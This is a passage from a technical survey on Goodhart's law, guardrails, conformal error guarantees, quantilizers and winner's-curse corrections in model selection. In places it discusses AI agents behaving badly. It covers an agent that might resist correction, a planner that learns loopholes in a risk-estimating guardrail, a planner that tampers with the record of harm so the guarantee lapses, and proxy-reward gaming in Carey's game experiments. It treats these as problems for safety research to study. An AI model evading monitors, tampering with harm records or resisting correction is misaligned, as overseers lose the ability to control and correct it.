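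*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) applies this idea to a robot crossing a room. The robot loses 1 point for each turn and 100 for running over a baby. With only these penalties, it avoids the baby but smashes the vases. Suppose its designers add that about one in six unfamiliar objects matters, and that the penalty for breaking one that matters is 10 points. The robot should then accept up to 1.7 extra turns to avoid an unfamiliar object.

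The designers may also underestimate how many objects matter. In Armstrong's example, they first say one in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, but in hindsight they care about one in three. A robot that notices this pattern can assume one in three from the start, and would then take up to 3.3 extra turns to avoid an object.

Abram Demski doubts that this solves the general problem. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he argues that a weighted average of imperfect objectives is another imperfect objective, which may also fail under strong optimisation. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 30% and the wrong ones share the other 70%. A compromise option scores 0.6 on every objective, so its average is 0.6. An extreme option scores 1 on all the wrong objectives and 0 on the true one, so its average is 0.7 and the agent prefers it. Without further assumptions, the agent is sure to give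 the true objective some consideration only if that objective's weight is above one half.

Armstrong replied that people's values probably involve steep losses when something important disappears. If the extreme option scored −5 on the true objective, its average would be −0.8 and the agent would choose the compromise. Demski agreed that such assumptions could help but doubted that they would be enough. The *AISC team report* adds that designers usually have little data about the actions that look best, so an agent has to rely heavily on its prior for those actions.

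In a discussion of Armstrong's proposal, Wei Dai objected that an agent with permanently vague values could waste enormous resources and might resist later attempts to correct it. Armstrong replied that the proposal was meant to prevent the disasters caused by maximising a narrow goal, not to produce an agent that accepts correction.

### A guardrail based on the worst plausible theory

An average can hide a small chance of disaster. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead propose a guardrail that estimates risk from the most pessimistic plausible theory. The guardrail is separate from the agent and blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a limit, so it doesn't rely on the agent to defer.

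The guardrail keeps a set of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. It calls a theory plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more likely theories. It then uses the highest chance of harm that any plausible theory predicts. Suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
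|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.1%, so a guardrail that used the average with a 5% limit would allow the action. With α = 5%, theories A and B are plausible, the estimate is 2%, and the guardrail still allows the action. With α = 0.5%, theory C is plausible too, and the guardrail blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the plausible set and the estimate is never below the true chance of harm, for any action at any time. The true theory needs only enough weight to count as plausible, whereas in an average, other theories might outweigh it even if it had 30% of the weight.

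The proof assumes that the true theory is in the set and has a positive prior probability, so the guardrail shares the weakness that Carey and Yudkowsky identified. The operator also has to choose α without knowing that probability. If that probability were one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee would require α below one in 100,000. The guardrail must also calculate the theories' probabilities exactly, and somebody must define what counts as harm.

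A small α also makes the guardrail very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, where a reward above a certain level caused an "explosion" that ended the episode. The test used 1,024 theories with equal prior probabilities, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but few when α was close to 1, and explosions were then frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

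### When a planner searches for actions that pass

If the assumptions hold, the bound is not subject to the optimizer's curse, because the guarantee covers all actions at once. Even a planner that tries a million actions won't find one that passes but has a true risk above the limit, except with probability at most δ.

The planner can still choose actions just below the limit, and these risks add up. In the experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the limit was 10% per action. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

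In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the bound, and the proof doesn't cover its errors. If the network underestimates the risk of even a few harmful plans, a planner that tries enough plans will probably find a harmful one that gets through, as in the blind-spot example. A planner that learns from each rejection could find one much sooner. One of the open problems Bengio and colleagues list is how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

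A planner might also interfere with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. They make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay plausible, and the guardrail can block a first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the true theory. If an attempt succeeds, the new data will favour the theory about recorded harm. The true theory may then drop out of the plausible set, in which case the guarantee no longer covers real harm.

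## Error guarantees for thresholds after selection

The bound for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail covers every action at once, but it holds only if the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. A deferral threshold can have a guarantee under weaker assumptions. The operator needs labelled cases that resemble the future ones, but doesn't need a theory of the world or even a good confidence score. However, if cases are selected by their score, the labelled cases and the future ones no longer resemble each other.

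### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that derive error guarantees from the rank of a new case among labelled ones. Suppose an operator wants at most 2% of all cases to end in a wrong answer that nobody reviews, and has 999 labelled cases that played no part in training. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the 999 cases and mark the wrong answers.
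2. Sort the wrong answers by confidence score and find the 20th highest score, say 0.91.
3. From then on, let the system answer only when its score is above 0.91, and defer everything else.

A new case becomes an unreviewed error only if its answer is wrong and scores above 0.91. That answer would then be among the 20 highest-scoring wrong answers of all 1,000 cases, old and new. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, each of the 1,000 has the same chance of being the new one. The chance of an unreviewed error is therefore at most 20/1,000, or 2%. This argument works for any model and any score, although a poor score will lead to a high threshold and many deferrals.

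The 2% is a share of all cases, so if the system answers 60% of them, its selective risk could be about 3.3%. To limit selective risk directly, the operator can fix a threshold in advance and count the errors among the cases it accepts. With 10 errors among 500 accepted cases, a standard binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3.4%. This calculation does not account for trying 20 thresholds and keeping the most attractive one. The simplest correction is to require 99.75% confidence at each threshold, which raises the limit for the same counts to about 4.5%. *Leveraging conformal prediction to annotate enzyme function space with limited false positives* (Ding, Luo and Luo, 2024) controls a related quantity, the expected share of false positives among the enzyme functions its system predicts.

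### What an average guarantee leaves open

The 2% is an average over both possible samples of labelled cases and new cases. If many operators followed the procedure with different samples, about one in twenty would have a true rate above 2.8%.

The guarantee is also an average over kinds of cases. A group that makes up 1% of cases could get a wrong, unreviewed answer every time without breaking the guarantee. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to chemical properties, warns that intervals containing the true value 90% of the time overall may do so more often for drug-like compounds and less often for environmental contaminants.

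An operator can calibrate each group separately, but needs enough labelled cases in each. With a 2% target, a group needs at least 49, and with exactly 49 the threshold has to be at or above the highest score of any wrong answer. A 0.1% target needs at least 999. The same limit applies to the search for drug molecules in *Calibrated Weighted Rank Aggregation for Virtual Screening* (2026), where n comparison molecules cannot give a p-value below 1/(n + 1). The operator also has to know the groups in advance, so separate calibration does not help with a blind spot that nobody has found.

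### How selection voids the guarantee

Suppose the system now writes 100 drafts for each question and compares only the highest-scoring one with the threshold of 0.91. The operator calibrated that threshold on single drafts. The highest-scoring draft is not exchangeable with those, because it was selected for its score.

The guarantee for single drafts allows 2% of them to be both wrong and above the threshold. If these drafts score higher than the right ones, one of them is selected whenever the pool contains any. A pool of 100 independent drafts contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

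The most direct repair is to calibrate the threshold on winning drafts. The operator runs the same best-of-100 search on every labelled question, checks only the winning draft, and sets the threshold from those results. The winners from calibration and deployment are then exchangeable, so the 2% guarantee holds again. The threshold may be so high that few winners pass, but the operator finds this out before deployment.

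This repair requires the selection process to stay fixed. It fails if the operator later raises the number of drafts, the search learns from earlier results, or applicants change their files once they know the threshold. The labelled cases must also represent all cases. Deferred cases alone don't, so random audits are useful here too.

### A limit on how much selection can do

A weaker guarantee survives even when nobody can recalibrate. Suppose selection makes every possible case at most k times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If a set of failures has a total probability of ε before selection, then

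P(failure after selection) = Σ P′(x) ≤ Σ k·P(x) = k·ε

where the sums run over the failures, and P and P′ are the probabilities before and after selection. The limit holds whatever the failures are, whether or not anyone has found them, and however misleading the score is.

For best-of-N, k is at most N, because a candidate must be in the pool to win and N draws make it at most N times as likely to be there as one draw. With N = 100, a failure that occurs in 0.1% of draws can therefore occur in at most 10% of selected outputs, close to the 9.5% in the original blind-spot example. For the protein searches that raised the score through hundreds of small changes, k could be extremely large, so the limit is useless.

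A KL penalty protects against rare failures much less than a limit on the largest probability ratio would, because it limits only the average log ratio. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of about 3.6 from the original model. Another policy with the same divergence could put 62% of its probability on a blind spot that had 0.1% under the original model.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule that fixes k directly. A quantilizer ranks the candidates of a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from it in proportion to the original probabilities. No candidate then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, states that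 quantilization is optimal among the strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

Sampling from the top 1% gives k = 100, so the quantilizer picks from the 0.1% blind spot at most 10% of the time. The table also shows the downside of limiting optimization this way. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.

| Share kept | k | Highest chance of picking a 0.1% blind spot | Highest chance of picking a one-in-10,000 solution | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
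|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 10% | 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| top 1% | 100 | 10% | 1% | 2.67 |
| top 0.2% | 500 | 50% | 5% | 3.17 |
| top 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 3.37 |

A quantilizer lowers the average score only modestly, but it greatly reduces the chance of finding rare solutions, because the limit applies to successes exactly as it applies to failures. If one candidate in 10,000 solves a problem and gets the top score, best-of-10,000 finds it 63% of the time, provided no blind spot interferes. A top-1% quantilizer picks it 1% of the time. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where good answers are fairly common and disasters are rare, but they are poorly suited to discovery.

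When errors differ in size, the limit applies to the average error. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the score overestimates a random candidate by c on average, it overestimates the quantilizer's choice by at most c/q on average. An operator who can tolerate an average overestimate of r would set q = c/r. They object that nobody has explained how to choose r or estimate c. Lowering q also tends to improve results only up to a point, and the improvement may stop quite suddenly.

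Carey shows that the limit on losses depends on the direction of the score's errors. If the score only overestimates, or underestimates by at most a known amount, the quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. If the score can underestimate without limit, huge unmeasured benefits in some candidates can offset huge losses in others, so the average over the base distribution gives no information about the top fraction.

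### Whether the base distribution is safe

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε, the fraction of ordinary candidates that are harmful. If ε is 1% and the harmful candidates score highest, a top-1% quantilizer (k = 100) picks only harmful ones. To guarantee a harm rate below 1% at the same k, ε must be below one in 10,000.

An operator can at least test this by random sampling, without having to search for the blind spot. If about 30,000 random candidates produced no failures, the operator would have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. This evidence applies only to the distribution tested, so the operator would need to test again if the model or the users changed.

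Repeated decisions weaken the limit. If an agent samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without the selection, which may matter if the harm takes several steps. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ranking complete plans and sampling from the top 10% keeps the factor k at 10, but the operator then needs a safe distribution over whole plans.

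Carey's experiments used recordings of people playing three simple video games as the base distribution. The proxy reward was deliberately wrong. In one game, it rewarded a hopping figure for leaning forward when the real aim was to keep moving. Agents trained to maximise the proxy did badly at the real aim in all three games, and quantilizers did better. But only the top-1% quantilizer in the hopping game clearly beat imitation of all the recordings. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents were neural networks that only approximated a quantilizer, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

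### Proteins designed by the model that scores them

Sometimes the designer knows how much selection changed the probability of each case and can correct the guarantee accordingly. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues did this for protein design in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). A model learns from measured proteins, and the designer uses it to propose new ones with high predicted values. The new proteins come from a different distribution, which depends on the training data. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift and assume that the relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same.

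Their method gives a range of plausible values for a designed protein:

1. Pick a possible value y, such as a brightness, and pretend that it is the designed protein's measured value.
2. Leave out each training protein in turn, train the model on the others plus the designed protein, and record the error on the one left out. Record the error on the designed protein too, using a model trained on all the original data.
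3. Weight each error by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the design procedure would produce that protein divided by its probability under the original sampling.
4. Keep y if the error on the designed protein is no larger than the weighted 90th percentile of all the errors.

Repeating this for every y gives a set that contains the true value at least 90% of the time, for any model and any amount of data. If all the weights are equal, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. The correction accounts for the dependence on the training data because the model in step 2, and the design procedure that uses it, change with the protein left out.

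The researchers tested the method on designs with known values, using a published dataset of the measured brightness of all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. They trained a simple regression model on 96, 192 or 384 of these combinations and sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ means stronger selection, and λ = 0 means none.

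For blue fluorescence, conformal coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) was close to the 90% target. It never exceeded 92.4% over 2,000 trials per setting, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. They did widen as selection got stronger. With 96 training proteins and λ = 4 or 6, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness in the dataset, so they gave the designer no useful information even though the guarantee still held.

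For red fluorescence, the width of the intervals was a reason not to raise λ above 2. Predicted brightness kept rising beyond that point, but the share of designs whose whole interval lay above the brightness of one parent protein fell.

The second test used over 8 million measured variants of a viral shell protein from gene therapy. The researchers had enough data to set aside 10,000 labelled proteins for calibration in each trial, so they did not have to retrain the model. Coverage was again very close to 90%. Almost all intervals were finite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% of designs got an infinite interval at λ = 7.

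In the basic version of the method, the interval is infinite when the designed protein carries more than 10% of the total weight. The weights are likelihood ratios, which average 1 over the original distribution, so 10,000 calibration proteins have a total weight of about 10,000. A design therefore exceeds 10% when selection has made it about 1,100 times as likely. This means a fixed amount of labelled data can support a 90% guarantee only up to a certain k.

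The same loss occurs with best-of-N selection. If all the drafts come from one population, a draft that scores higher than a fraction u of that population has a likelihood ratio of N·uᴺ⁻¹. For N = 100, nearly all the weight falls on the few highest-scoring labelled cases, so 999 labels provide about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones.

Designers often know the likelihood ratios because they chose both distributions. In other applications, researchers have to estimate them. The drug-screening study, for example, trained a classifier to distinguish its comparison molecules from the molecules under test, and derived weights from the classifier's output. Errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to designs on average, so it may not hold if a laboratory makes 100 designs and orders only the one with the best interval.

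### What recalibration cannot repair

An easier response to overconfidence is to recalibrate by replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score. If winners with a score of 0.99 turn out to be right 70% of the time, the operator can relabel 0.99 as 0.70. A deferral rule with a threshold of 0.9 will then send them to a human. But if relabelling doesn't change the order of the scores, a search will still pick the same draft from the blind spot.

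In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a model with an ideal one of the same accuracy that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. With 80% accuracy, the ideal model makes no errors until coverage exceeds 80%, and at 90% coverage it is right on 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the accepted cases. They bound how far a real model falls short of this ideal by a sum of separate terms for noise in the labels, the model's limited capacity, ranking error, the finite sample, and practical problems such as a change in the data.

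Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases at a given coverage. Suppose two groups of cases both score 0.95, and the model is right on 98% of one and 60% of the other. Any function of the score alone gives both groups the same value. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, improved calibration but not ranking. Methods that used more information about each input or combined several models did improve ranking. Such methods would separate the two groups if their inputs differ in a way the score doesn't reflect.

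### Fresh data for winners

The optimizer's curse also affects test results when an operator tries many models, prompts or thresholds on the same questions and keeps the best. The operator can correct this by retesting the selected one on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Is Not Learning*, compare the limits on the error with and without fresh questions. Suppose K candidates are compared with the current model on m questions. The chance that some candidate which is no real improvement appears better by more than β is at most

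K · exp(−m·β² / (2σ²))

where σ measures the noise per question. If one chosen candidate instead faces m fresh questions, the factor K disappears. With 1,000 questions, a margin of 10 percentage points and σ = 1, the limit for fresh questions is 0.7%. For 50 candidates on reused questions it is 34%. About 780 more questions would make up the difference, so reuse is affordable with a fixed list of candidates. It gets much harder to control when each candidate depends on how earlier ones scored.

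They applied this to language models that write their own training tasks and learn from them. Each training round produces an updated model, and existing systems keep every update. Between 47% and 77% of the updates were harmful, meaning they did not make correct answers more likely on separate questions. Keeping an update only if it beat the current model on fresh questions cut the harmful share of accepted updates to 13–16%. Accepting the same number of updates at random left the harmful share unchanged. The rule required only a positive difference, with no safety margin, so the formula gives no guarantee for these runs.

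### Self-improvement loops

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how much the scores in such loops overstate progress. In the experiments, a language model rewrites its own instructions, producing four versions at a time. The loop scores them on the same small set of questions in every round and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

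In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, the final score on the loop's own questions was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The problem was worst when there was little room for real improvement. When a model started from good instructions, the average reported gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks, with four runs on each, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0 points.

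An established prompt optimiser, GEPA, had the same problem. With 16 questions it put its improvement on one task at 38.8 points when the real figure was 19.2. (GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so this concerns the scores it uses for selection and not its published gains.)

Scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average error in the reported gain. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many real gains. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

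An accurate number did not improve selection in the loops. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that picked a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs, none of these rules beat keeping whatever scored higher. A strict significance test lost 7 and 12 points of real improvement on one task because it rejected good changes as well as bad ones.

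The final accuracies reported by Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, although their results may seem to conflict with it. Their full system was clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but it also trained the model on saved solutions. Without that training, its average mathematics score was within 0.3 points of the best earlier system's on all four models they tested. Using fresh questions kept out most harmful updates but added little to the final score.

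### Correcting the winner's score without new data

When fresh data are unavailable, an analyst can try to correct the winner's score statistically. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compare the main methods for experiments that test several options and adopt the best performer. They point out that the overstatement can be measured against the winner's true rate or against the best option's true rate. If the winner measured 74%, its true rate is 67%, and the best option's true rate is 70%, the overstatement is 7 points by the first measure and 4 by the second. The 3-point difference is the regret, the loss from picking the wrong option.

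No method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, was best at removing the bias when the options were nearly equal. When the options differed a lot, the uncorrected score was best. When they differed moderately, resampling methods often had the smallest typical error, but they were sensitive to their settings. The uncorrected comparison was also best for choosing the option, because it uses all the data to choose. Drafts from one model tend to be similar in quality, so a deferral system is probably closest to the nearly equal case, where correction matters most.

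One can also limit the overstatement in advance. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove that the best of M unbiased scores overstates the best true value by at most c·√V on average, where V is the sum of the scores' variances. The constant c depends on how the errors are related:

| Errors in the scores | c | c for M = 8 |
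|---|---|---|
| any relation | √((M − 1)/M) | 0.94 |
| no pair negatively correlated | (M − 1)/M | 0.88 |
| independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) | 0.66 |

The middle and last constants are new, and smaller ones would not hold in general. In one example, Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight ways of running the same language model on 64 questions. Each score had a standard error of about 6 points, so √V was about 17 and the limit was 14.9 points. The actual overstatement was 3.1 points, and the chosen configuration was on average 0.4 points worse than the best.

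They also gave each configuration its own eight questions, for the same total of 64. This made the errors independent, which lowers c, but each score was much noisier, and the overstatement rose to 18.9 points. With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to test all candidates on the same questions, because an unusually easy set then raises every score and hardly affects which candidate wins.

These limits hold for any noise with finite variance, even if it follows a power law of the kind that makes selection harmful. They are very loose for large pools. With 1,000 independent scores of equal variance, the limit is about 22 standard deviations, while normal noise would produce 3.24. The limits also require each score to be right on average for its own candidate, so they don't apply to a confidence score that is always near 1 on a certain kind of wrong answer.
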